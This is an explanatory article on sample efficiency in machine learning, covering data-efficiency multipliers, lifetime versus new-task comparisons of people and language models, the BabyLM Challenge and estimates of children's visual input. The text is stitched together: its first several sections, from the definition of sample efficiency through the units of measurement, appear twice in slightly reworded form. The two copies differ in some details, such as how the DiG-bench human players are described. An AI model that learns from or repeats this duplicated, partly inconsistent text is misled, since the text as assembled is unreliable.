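# Sample efficiency: how much data machine learning needs compared with people, and what narrows the gap

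## What sample efficiency is and how it is measured

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Many researchers call it "data efficiency". If one chess program plays as well after 100 practice games as another does after 1,000, the first is more sample-efficient.

The term comes up most often in comparisons between machines and people, and people tend to do very well in them. An adult can usually play a new board game sensibly after watching a round or two, and a student can read an unfamiliar notation after a few worked lines. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and programs had ten lives each to learn new video games. The median human participant solved nine games out of ten. A deep reinforcement-learning program that started from scratch finished no levels, and agents that relied on a language model alone never solved more than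 one level in any game.

Newer language models do better at this sort of thing and can often pick up a new notation from one example, but only after training on trillions of words. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that such models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children. Whether they are fast or slow learners depends on whether one counts that training data, and much of the disagreement on the subject comes from people counting different things.

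### How a network learns

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The adjustable numbers in these steps are called parameters, or weights, and large language models have billions or trillions of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the guesses are useless.

Training reduces a model's loss, which is its average prediction error. Language models read text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter on average than English words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.0 corresponds to about as much uncertainty as an even choice among 20 tokens. The loss can't reach zero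 because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss that more data or more parameters could still remove is called the reducible loss.

Gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting the network's parameters after each small batch of examples. For each batch, the computer works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, then changes every parameter slightly in that direction. One example usually changes the network only slightly, so training takes a great many of them.

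Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Finetuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as legal documents or examples of following instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards. It makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or a judge scores them, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring rollouts more likely.

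With in-context learning, the user puts examples or instructions into the prompt (the text the model receives as input), and the model uses them for the task at hand. This does not change the model's weights, so the model loses what it learned once that text is gone.

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher can also be the same model under better conditions, for instance with helpful notes in its prompt. A teacher can supply more information than ordinary text, which shows only which token came next, because it also gives probabilities for all the other tokens. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that these probabilities show the student which wrong answers resemble the right one.

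Every learner also has a prior, which is what it knows or assumes before it sees its first example. A network with random weights starts with very little, while a pretrained model or a teenager starts with a lot.

### The data-efficiency multiplier

Comparing two methods takes a common standard of performance. Fix a loss or an accuracy, find how much data each method needs to get there, and divide:

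multiplier = D_baseline / D_method

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) defines data efficiency as a multiplier, where 4 means that the baseline needs four times as much data to do equally well. The same result can sound less impressive as the share of data saved, which is 1 − 1/multiplier. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a multiplier of 1.34 for one of its models, which means 25 percent less text.

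To estimate how much data the baseline would need to match a new method's loss, researchers train the baseline on a few different amounts of data, draw a curve through the results, and find where it meets that loss. Mandal and colleagues, for example, trained a group of networks on 100 million tokens and got a combined loss of 2.987. Their baseline, a reference recipe named nanochat, reached 3.0026 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.9668 with 1.4 billion, so it would reach 2.987 with about 1.29 billion. Dividing that by 100 million gives a multiplier of 12.9.

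That number belongs to one target. A made-up example shows how much the target can matter. Suppose that a baseline learner's error rate after d examples is 1/√d, so that 100 examples bring it down to 10 percent. A second learner follows the same rule but starts out with knowledge worth 90 examples, which makes its error 1/√(d + 90). A third learner starts from nothing but gets four times as much out of each example, for an error of 1/√(4d). The examples that each one needs are:

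| Target error | Baseline | Head start of 90 examples | Four times as much from each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 (multiplier 10) | 25 (multiplier 4) |
| 5% | 400 | 310 (multiplier 1.3) | 100 (multiplier 4) |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,910 (multiplier 1.01) | 2,500 (multiplier 4) |

The head start looks like much the better method at a target of 10 percent, but it is already the worse one at 5 percent. Its multiplier is also very sensitive to the size of the head start. If the head start is worth 96 examples instead of 90, the second learner needs only 4 more to reach 10 percent, and its multiplier rises from 10 to 25. For any target looser than about 10.5 percent, the original head start is enough by itself, and the ratio has no meaning.

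The two patterns come from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). They suggest the head start as a model of transfer from earlier training, and the constant factor as a model of better or better-chosen data. The multiplier is constant for some real methods and changes for others. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to results between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for their methods and for the baseline fell at nearly the same rate, which predicts a roughly constant multiplier at larger scales. In *Latent Feedback*, the multiplier grows with the amount of distinct text and with the number of passes over it.

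### Lifetime and new-task comparisons

The second learner's multiplier in the table depends on whether we count the 90 earlier examples that gave it a head start. If we do, it needs 100 examples in all to reach 10 percent error, as many as the baseline, so its multiplier is 1. If we count only the 10 later examples, its multiplier is 10.

People and language models can be compared in two ways, depending on which data is counted. A lifetime comparison counts all the data a person has had since birth and all the data that went into a model. A new-task comparison counts only the extra data that an educated person and an already trained model each need to learn one new thing. The total data and the data for the new task can differ greatly even in a small experiment. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models on 4 billion tokens in total, of which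 4 million came from the subject they wanted the model to learn. Their multipliers, up to 1.87 for an improved way of finetuning, count only the 4 million.

The same model can do very badly on the first comparison and reasonably well on the second. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, like its rivals, was trained on far more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested it, without changing its weights, on 70 invented text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by experiment. On levels that both Gemini and human players beat, Gemini averaged 46 steps and the humans 49, a difference well within chance.

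That result somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the average excludes levels it failed. Gemini won only 18 of the 70 games, while at least one person won each game on a first attempt. The players were mostly people who like puzzles, not a random sample. When the researchers told Gemini the rules, it won 69 games, so its difficulty was mostly in learning them. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, won 50 without the rules. The new-task evidence here suggests that the models learn about as fast as people when they learn at all, but more often fail to learn.

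Comparisons on new tasks can still disagree. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, relies on cases like a novel notation or an unfamiliar programming interface, where a model often needs only one example or one reading of the documentation in its prompt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the reverse in his 2026 essay *The Sample Efficiency Black Hole*. He writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, whereas a pretrained model needs at least hundreds of experts producing examples for each skill, and then hundreds to thousands of rollouts on each practice task. Both could be right, because the post is about what a model picks up from its prompt, while Patel is counting what it takes to get a skill into the weights. Patel's numbers are less well supported than they sound, though, because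 his evidence is largely job listings and revenue at the companies that sell such data. Those show what developers are willing to buy, which may be more than the models need.

People most easily confuse the two comparisons when the example is driving. A teenager learns in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. The LessWrong post objects that the teenager already has nearly two decades of experience of the physical world. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whom the post discusses, accepted this in the comments but denied that it closes the gap. He argued that no general learning algorithm today could train on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice, or somebody would have built self-driving cars that way. The post's author replied that such a model might be too big for a car's computer, and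 gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system would learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment. Byrnes is right at least that counting the teenager's childhood doesn't close the gap by itself, since it would still have to be shown that a machine can learn as much from a lifetime's worth of data.

### Data and computation

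The amount of data a network needs is separate from the amount of computation. A network can train on the same text repeatedly, and each pass (an epoch) takes as much computation as the same length of new text but adds no new samples. Mandal and colleagues needed a total of 960 passes over the 100 million tokens, spread over five training runs, to reach their figure of 12.9. That is about 96 billion token readings, which may be worthwhile for a researcher who has run out of text, but perhaps not for one who has to pay for the computing.

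*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) defines a compute multiplier as the computation a baseline needs to reach a given performance, divided by the computation the method needs to reach the same performance. A method that needs much less data than the baseline can still need much more computation, which puts its compute multiplier well below 1.

Most developers have optimised for computation. They can use a fixed amount of computation for more parameters or more data, and the compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Kim and colleagues cite a well-known recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. While fresh text is plentiful, developers have little reason to get more out of each token, according to the LessWrong post. The amount of data used to train a model is therefore an upper bound on the amount it needed. The true requirement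 could be a good deal lower, but training on less data would take more computation.

### What else moves the figure

The starting point and the target affect the measurement, as the made-up learners showed, and so does the unit. In a common test on old Atari video games, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) allowed its program 100,000 steps per game. Each step covers four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Comparing steps in one paper with frames in another without converting them gives a result that is off by a factor of four.

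Some units don't count reasoning, which can be most of the work. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of visual puzzle games without instructions, counts only actions that change the state of the game, so a model or a person can reason for any length of time between moves without adding to the count. According to *Schema* (2026), the score gives later levels more weight and applies a quadratic penalty when an agent takes more actions than the human baseline. A score of 25 percent therefore doesn't mean that the agent needed four times as many moves as the baseline.

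The choice of test changes the multiplier, even for the same trained networks. The system with a multiplier of 12.9 on loss had multipliers of 13.2, 14.7 and 19.9 on three question-answering benchmarks. I would not read much into this spread. On the benchmark where the multiplier was 14.7, a smaller version of the system with a worse loss had a multiplier of 17.0, but the two versions' accuracies differed by only about half a percentage point, less than the standard error.

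## What sample efficiency is and how it is measured

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Many researchers call it "data efficiency". If one chess program plays as well after 100 practice games as another does after 1,000, the first is more sample-efficient.

The term comes up most often in comparisons between machines and people, who tend to do very well. An adult can usually play a new board game sensibly after watching a round or two, and a student can read an unfamiliar notation after a few worked lines. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and programs had ten lives to learn each of ten new video games. The median person solved nine of the games. A deep reinforcement-learning program that started from scratch finished no levels, and agents that relied on a language model alone never solved more than one level in any game.

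Newer language models do better at this kind of task and can often pick up a new notation from one example. But they were first trained on trillions of words. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that such models receive roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children. Whether they are fast or slow learners depends on whether one counts that training data or only the examples of the new task, and much of the disagreement about sample efficiency comes from people counting different things.

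### How a network learns

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the network's parameters, or weights, and large language models have billions or trillions of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the guesses are useless.

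Training uses a measure of average prediction error called the loss. Language models process text as tokens, units somewhat shorter on average than an English word, and at each point they assign a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.0 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. The loss can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The part that more data or parameters could still remove is called the reducible loss.

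Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. For each small batch of examples, the computer works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction. One example usually changes the network only slightly, so training takes a great many of them.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Finetuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose, such as legal documents or examples of following instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or a judge gives each rollout a score, or reward, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring rollouts more likely.

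With in-context learning, the user puts examples or instructions into the prompt (the text the model receives as input), and the model uses them for the task at hand. Its weights don't change, so it loses what it learned once that text is removed.

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher can also be the same model under better conditions, such as with helpful notes in its prompt. A teacher can supply more information than ordinary text because it gives a probability for every possible next token, while text shows only which token came next. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that these probabilities show the student which wrong answers resemble the right one.

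Every learner also has a prior, which is what it knows or assumes before its first example. A network with random weights has a very limited prior, while a pretrained model or a teenager has an extensive one.

### The data-efficiency multiplier

Comparing two methods takes a common standard of performance. Fix a loss or an accuracy, find how much data each method needs to get there, and divide:

multiplier = D_baseline / D_method

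*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) defines data efficiency as a multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means that the baseline needs four times as much data to do equally well. The share of data that a method saves is 1 − 1/multiplier. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a multiplier of 1.34 for one of its models, which means that the model needs about 25 percent less text than the baseline.

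Researchers train the baseline on a few dataset sizes, draw a curve through the losses, and read off how much data the baseline would need to match the new method's loss. Mandal and colleagues, for example, trained a group of networks on 100 million tokens and got a combined loss of 2.987. Their baseline, a reference recipe called nanochat, reached 3.0026 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.9668 with 1.4 billion, so it would need about 1.29 billion to reach 2.987. Dividing by 100 million gives a multiplier of 12.9.

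That number belongs to one target, and a made-up example shows how much the target can matter. Suppose that a baseline learner's error rate after d examples is 1/√d, so that 100 examples bring it down to 10 percent. A second learner follows the same rule but starts out with knowledge worth 90 examples, which makes its error 1/√(d + 90). A third starts from nothing but gets four times as much out of each example, for an error of 1/√(4d). The examples that each one needs are:

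| Target error | Baseline | Head start of 90 examples | Four times as much from each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 (multiplier 10) | 25 (multiplier 4) |
| 5% | 400 | 310 (multiplier 1.3) | 100 (multiplier 4) |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,910 (multiplier 1.01) | 2,500 (multiplier 4) |

The head start looks like a much better method at a target of 10 percent, but it is already the worse one at 5 percent. The multiplier is also very sensitive to the size of the head start. With 96 examples' worth of knowledge instead of 90, the second learner needs only 4 more examples to reach 10 percent, and its multiplier rises from 10 to 25. For any target looser than about 10.5 percent, the original head start is enough by itself, and the multiplier has no meaning.

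The two patterns come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). They suggest the head start as a model of transfer from earlier training, and the constant factor as a model of better or better-chosen data. In practice, the multiplier is steady for some methods and changes for others. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to results between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for their methods and for the baseline fell at nearly the same rate, which predicts a roughly constant multiplier at larger scales. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, the multiplier grows with the amount of distinct text and with the number of passes over it.

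### Lifetime and new-task comparisons

The second learner's multiplier in the table depends on whether the 90 examples that gave it a head start count as data. If they do, it needs 100 examples to reach 10 percent error, as many as the baseline, so its multiplier is 1. If they don't, it needs only 10, so its multiplier is 10.

The same choice gives two separate comparisons between people and language models. A lifetime comparison sets all the data a person has had since birth against all the data used to train a model. A new-task comparison takes an educated person and a trained model and asks how much extra data each needs to learn one new thing. The two amounts can differ greatly even in a small experiment. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the subject they wanted the model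 to learn. Their multipliers, up to 1.87 for an improved way of finetuning, are based only on those 4 million.

A model can do much worse than people on the first comparison and about as well on the second. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, like its rivals, was trained on far more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested it, without changing its weights, on 70 invented text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by experiment. On levels that both Gemini and human players beat, Gemini took 46 steps on average and the humans took 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

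That result makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the average excludes levels it failed. Gemini won only 18 of the 70 games, while Claude Opus 5, the strongest model on the full set, won 50. When the researchers told Gemini the rules, it won 69, so its difficulty was mostly in learning them. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, but many of the players were keen puzzle-solvers, and the researchers collected data on their play only to confirm that a person could win each game. The step counts show that when a trained model can learn a new game, it can do so as quickly as a person.

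Comparisons on new tasks can still disagree. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, relies on cases like a novel notation or an unfamiliar programming interface, where one example or one reading of the documentation in the prompt is often enough. But in his 2026 essay *The Sample Efficiency Black Hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, whereas a pretrained model needs at least hundreds of experts producing examples for each skill, and then hundreds to thousands of rollouts on each practice task. Both could be right, because the post counts what a model picks up from its prompt and Patel counts what it takes to get a skill into the weights. Patel's evidence is weaker than his numbers make it sound, because it consists largely of job listings and revenue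 at the companies that sell such data. Those show what developers are willing to buy, which may be more than the models need.

People most easily confuse task-specific and lifetime comparisons when they discuss driving. A teenager learns in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. The post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the teenager arrives with nearly two decades of experience of the world. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post discusses, accepted this in the comments but denied that it closes the gap. He argued that no general learning algorithm today could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice after the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, because otherwise somebody would have built self-driving cars that way. The post's author replied that such a model might be too big for a car's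 computer, and gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment. Byrnes is right at least that counting the teenager's childhood only changes the comparison to a lifetime one, in which it still has to be shown that the machine needs no more data than the person.

### Data and computation

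Data and computation are separate resources. A network can train on the same text repeatedly, and each pass (an epoch) takes as much computation as the same length of fresh text but adds no new samples. To reach 12.9, Mandal and colleagues made a total of 960 passes over the 100 million tokens across five training runs, or about 96 billion token readings. That may be worthwhile for a researcher who has run out of text, but not for one who has to pay for the computers.

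When computation is the limited resource, methods can be compared by their compute multiplier, which *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) defines as the baseline's computation divided by the method's at equal performance. A method that needs much less data than the baseline can still have a compute multiplier well below 1.

Most developers have optimised for computation. With a fixed amount of it, they can use more parameters or more data, and the compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Kim and colleagues cite a standard recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that developers have little reason to get more out of each token while fresh text is plentiful. The amount of data used to train a model is therefore an upper bound on what it needed. With more computation,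 much less data could have been enough.

### What else moves the figure

Measurements of sample efficiency must use the same unit to be comparable. In a common test on old Atari video games, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) allowed its program 100,000 steps per game. Each step covers four frames, so this equals 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Comparing steps in one paper with frames in another would therefore introduce a fourfold error.

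Some units of measurement leave out most of the work a learner does. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of visual puzzle games without instructions, counts only actions that change the state of the game, so models and people can both reason for as long as they like between moves without affecting the count. According to *Schema* (2026), the score gives later levels more weight and penalizes an agent quadratically for taking more actions than the human baseline, so a score of 25 percent doesn't mean that the agent needed four times as many moves as the baseline.

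The multiplier depends on the test, even for the same trained networks. Mandal and colleagues' system had a multiplier of 12.9 when measured by loss, but 13.2, 14.7 and 19.9 on three question-answering benchmarks. Much of that spread may be noise. On the benchmark where the system's multiplier was 14.7, a version with less training and a worse loss had a multiplier of 17.0, but the two versions' accuracies differed by only about half a percentage point, less than the standard error.

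The multiplier also depends on how well the baseline is tuned. Kotha and Liang changed only the schedule on which the steps of gradient descent shrink towards the end of training, and data efficiency on a mathematics dataset rose 28-fold. Almost any method could show a large multiplier against a carelessly tuned baseline. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) describes this problem in Atari research, where newer programs took many more training steps per step of play than the older ones they beat. The curve fitted to the baseline's results adds some uncertainty too. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the ratio depends on which formula one fits, though less so as the data grows. The best-known figure from Kim and colleagues, a multiplier of 5.17, is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size; the best group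 of networks they actually trained reached 3.75.

Some researchers avoid the ratio. The Atari test fixes a small amount of data and compares scores. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) averages a model's accuracy over every amount of finetuning data from 0 to 5,000 examples, so a model that learns early scores close to 1. These measures don't require a target level, but they don't show how much data a better method would save.

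The hardest choice is whether to count repeated and imagined experience as data. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) compared two Atari programs that each had about 100,000 real steps of play. One trained on 3.2 million samples replayed from memory, and the other on 15.2 million samples from a simulator it had learned. By the usual convention, which counts only real steps, they used the same amount of data. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes objected to that convention, citing AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if all but 100 of those games could have happened "in its head", he wrote, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. He accepted ignoring replay when the practical problem is a shortage of data, but thought that doing so missed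 the point in a comparison with people, since a person who is replaying a memory is not taking in anything new meanwhile. Another commenter asked whether people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes thought not, but neither of them offered a count of human simulations to compare with the machine's millions of imagined games.

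## How much data people and language models learn from

By the age of five, a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words, while developers train current open language models on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Published estimates of the gap range from a thousandfold to a millionfold. If visual input counts as data, the child may have received more data than the model.

### Words heard and read

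Complete recordings of a childhood are hard to make, so Frank worked from samples. He used a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the speech around a child. At that rate, a child hears 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by age 20. Children who grow up with little speech around them hear about a tenth as much, or 6 million words by age five and, if they don't read, about 30 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, adds at least 10 million words a year, which brings a keen reader's total to about 400 million by age 20.

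At the same monthly rates, a 12-year-old would have heard 14 million to 144 million words of speech. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child gets, uses 100 million words as a round number for the first 13 years. That may be too high, since *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites recordings of children under four which suggest a few million adult words a year, and so tens of millions by age 12. Patel estimates about 200 million words by adulthood, assuming an average of 2,000 words an hour. That takes 100,000 hours, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years, so he is counting every waking hour.

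Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but the developers of open models often publish it. The LessWrong post lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing the two ends of that range by the human counts gives these ratios:

| Person | Words heard and read | Ratio at 15 trillion tokens | Ratio at 40 trillion tokens |
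|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little speech | 6 million | 2.5 million | 6.7 million |
| Five-year-old, much speech | 60 million | 250,000 | 670,000 |
| 13-year-old, BabyLM's round number | 100 million | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| 20-year-old, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 500,000 | 1.3 million |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| 20-year-old, keen reader | 400 million | 37,500 | 100,000 |

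Tokens are somewhat shorter than words, so counting the models' text in words would lower every ratio by roughly a quarter. That is a small change, since the ratio varies by a factor of more than 60 depending only on which person the models are compared with.

### Why published estimates differ

The lowest well-known estimate comes from a 2026 conversation among the leaders of Google's Gemini project. One of them said that people learn a thousand times more efficiently than current language models, and compared the billion words a person might hear in a lifetime with the trillions in a training set. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes the remark to Noam Shazeer, but the attribution is unreliable because the transcript also gives the same joke about twins to two different speakers.

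The ratio of one trillion tokens to a billion words is 1,000. With 15 to 40 trillion tokens, it is 15,000 to 40,000. Even at the top of Frank's range, a person would not have heard and read a billion words until about age 47.

A thousandfold gap was about right for older models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 500 billion tokens, 1,250 times what a keen reader takes in by age 20. Training sets have since grown by a factor of 30 to 80, while the amount of language people hear has stayed the same, so estimates of the gap quickly become too low.

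Patel's estimate, at the other end, is a gap of close to a millionfold. He assumes that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. With his figure of 200 million for a person, a full millionfold gap would require 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest training set in the table. Some undisclosed model may have used that much, but for documented models, the ratio reaches a million only in comparison with people who have heard unusually little language.

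The people who hear the least speech matter most for sample efficiency. A child who hears a tenth as much speech as another still learns to talk, and Frank points out that such a child can still pick up the rules of a new board game at school. So children in talkative families don't need most of the speech they hear to reach that level. The speech a child hears and the text a model is trained on are both upper bounds on what each needed, so the ratio between them could be larger or smaller than the ratio of the amounts needed.

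People and language models also end up knowing different things. A frontier model can answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, and nobody learns all that from 400 million words. But a five-year-old can do things that a text model can't. To say how many times more data a model needs than a person, we have to compare them at the same level of performance. The simplest way to do that is to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and see what it can do.

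### What models learn from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. Its Strict track allows 100 million words of training text and its Strict-Small track allows 10 million, which is within Frank's range for a five-year-old. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers want more data-efficient training methods and models that can help researchers understand human learners.

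Entrants may choose their own text, but the organisers supply a collection of 100 million words. About 29 million of those words are speech directed at children, and the rest come mainly from children's books, film subtitles, everyday conversation and the Simple English edition of Wikipedia. Since 2025, entrants to the text tracks have also been limited to the equivalent of ten passes over their full word allowance. In the 2024 round, more passes had given better results, which favoured teams with more computers. The organisers also thought it implausible that a child would be exposed to the same text dozens or hundreds of times.

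The tests cover grammar and understanding. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets an item right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. A group of tasks called GLUE tests understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a passage answers a question. Models are first finetuned on up to 10,000 examples of each GLUE task. The 2025 round had nine tests of models without finetuning and seven of models after finetuning, as *Once Upon a Time* (2025) describes.

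Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give average scores on the language tasks, out of 100:

| System | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older design with plain next-token training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner (best variant) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning 2025 entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. The winning 2025 entry in the smaller track only fills in hidden tokens, but its training adjusts which tokens are hidden to focus on those that are hard to predict. Trained on 10 million words, it scored higher than GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so its data-efficiency multiplier is above 10 at that target. However, the organisers call their GPT-2 a naive baseline, and a better-tuned one would lower the multiplier. In the larger track, no 2025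 entry beat the previous year's winner.

Charpentier and colleagues found that some of these models, trained on 100 million words, did about as well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. Most of those trillions were therefore unnecessary for learning to choose the grammatical sentence, and the ratios of 100,000 and more in the first table greatly exaggerate how much data a network needs for that task. Ten passes over 100 million words still amount to a billion words, which is more than a child takes in but far less than 15 trillion.

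The entries did less well on tests of understanding. On GLUE, they all scored below both people and the large Llama model, even after finetuning. On EWoK, which tests everyday knowledge about the physical and social world, they stayed below 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a supplementary test because its results seem noisy, but a model that did nearly as well as people would score clearly higher even with the noise. A prize-winning 2025 paper tested whether models detect violations of the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying on topic and saying neither too much nor too little. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

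The models' most important shortfall compared with people is in learning new tasks. The organisers wanted to replace finetuning with instructions in the prompt, which would have taken less computation, but found that models trained on so little data can't reliably learn that way. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that in-context learning relies on appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the Strict track's allowance. The child in Frank's example, who can learn a board game from an explanation, has had at most a few tens of millions of words. Current training methods don't produce that ability from the same amount of text.

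### Teaching models more like children

Curriculum learning gives a model easy text before hard text, much as parents use short sentences and few words at first and harder language as the child grows. The idea is that children learn from less data because it comes in a better order. Curriculum learning was the most popular approach in the 2025 challenge and in the earlier rounds, but it has not produced the best systems in any of them. Those came from changes to the network's design or to what it learned to predict.

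Wilcox and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded from the first round that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, but so far not by mechanisms that resemble a child's. A researcher who took part in 2024 was a little more hopeful, writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that taking some inspiration from how people acquire language can help, as can recombining the data in new ways. Neither Wilcox and colleagues nor the participant attributed much of the 100,000-fold gap to the order of the training data.

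Conversation is one of Frank's possible explanations for the gap. Children hear much of their language in exchanges they take part in, while a model in pretraining cannot interact. The 2025 round added a track to test something like this. The winning system was trained by reinforcement learning to write endings to stories, with a Llama model's scores for coherence, readability and creativity as rewards. It averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of plain GPT-2 trained on ordinary text. That is discouraging for this kind of feedback, but scoring stories is a poor substitute for a parent answering a child's question about an object the child is holding. Frank worried from the start that even the best network might fail without coherent, interactive dialogue about the here and now. The largest collection of transcripts of such talk is too small to train a large model.

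He also mentioned a way around the shortage, which is to have a large language model write simple stories with a small vocabulary and train a small model on them. The small models are surprisingly competent. In a comparison with the data a person learns from in a lifetime, though, the large model's training data also counts, and that was an internet's worth of text.

The 2026 round of BabyLM keeps the limits of 10 million and 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) also announces a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, which will show how much the results depend on English.

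### Counting what children see

So far the count has left out nearly everything that reaches a child's brain. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, made the best-known attempt to include it, in slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard. As the LessWrong post sets out his estimate, the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, each of which carries 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The total is

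2,000,000 × 10 × 57,600,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or 1.15 petabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, comes to 20 terabytes. By this count the four-year-old has already received about 57 times as much data as the model.

The post's author accepts the approach but corrects three of the numbers, most of all the rate per fibre. Recordings of guinea pig retinal cells responding to natural scenes suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see much the same thing, so the second adds perhaps 20 percent more information rather than doubling the total. That leaves about 12 million bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has therefore received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes.

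The third correction is to the amount of text. Open training sets now contain up to 40 trillion tokens, which take up 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits when stored at 16 bits each. But English is so predictable that a token carries only about 4 bits of information, which reduces the total to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The 12-year-old has seen 15 times as much data as the corpus contains when measured by information, and about 4 times as much when measured by storage. For the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison, the corrected ratios are about 4 by information and roughly 1 by storage, compared with his figure of 57.

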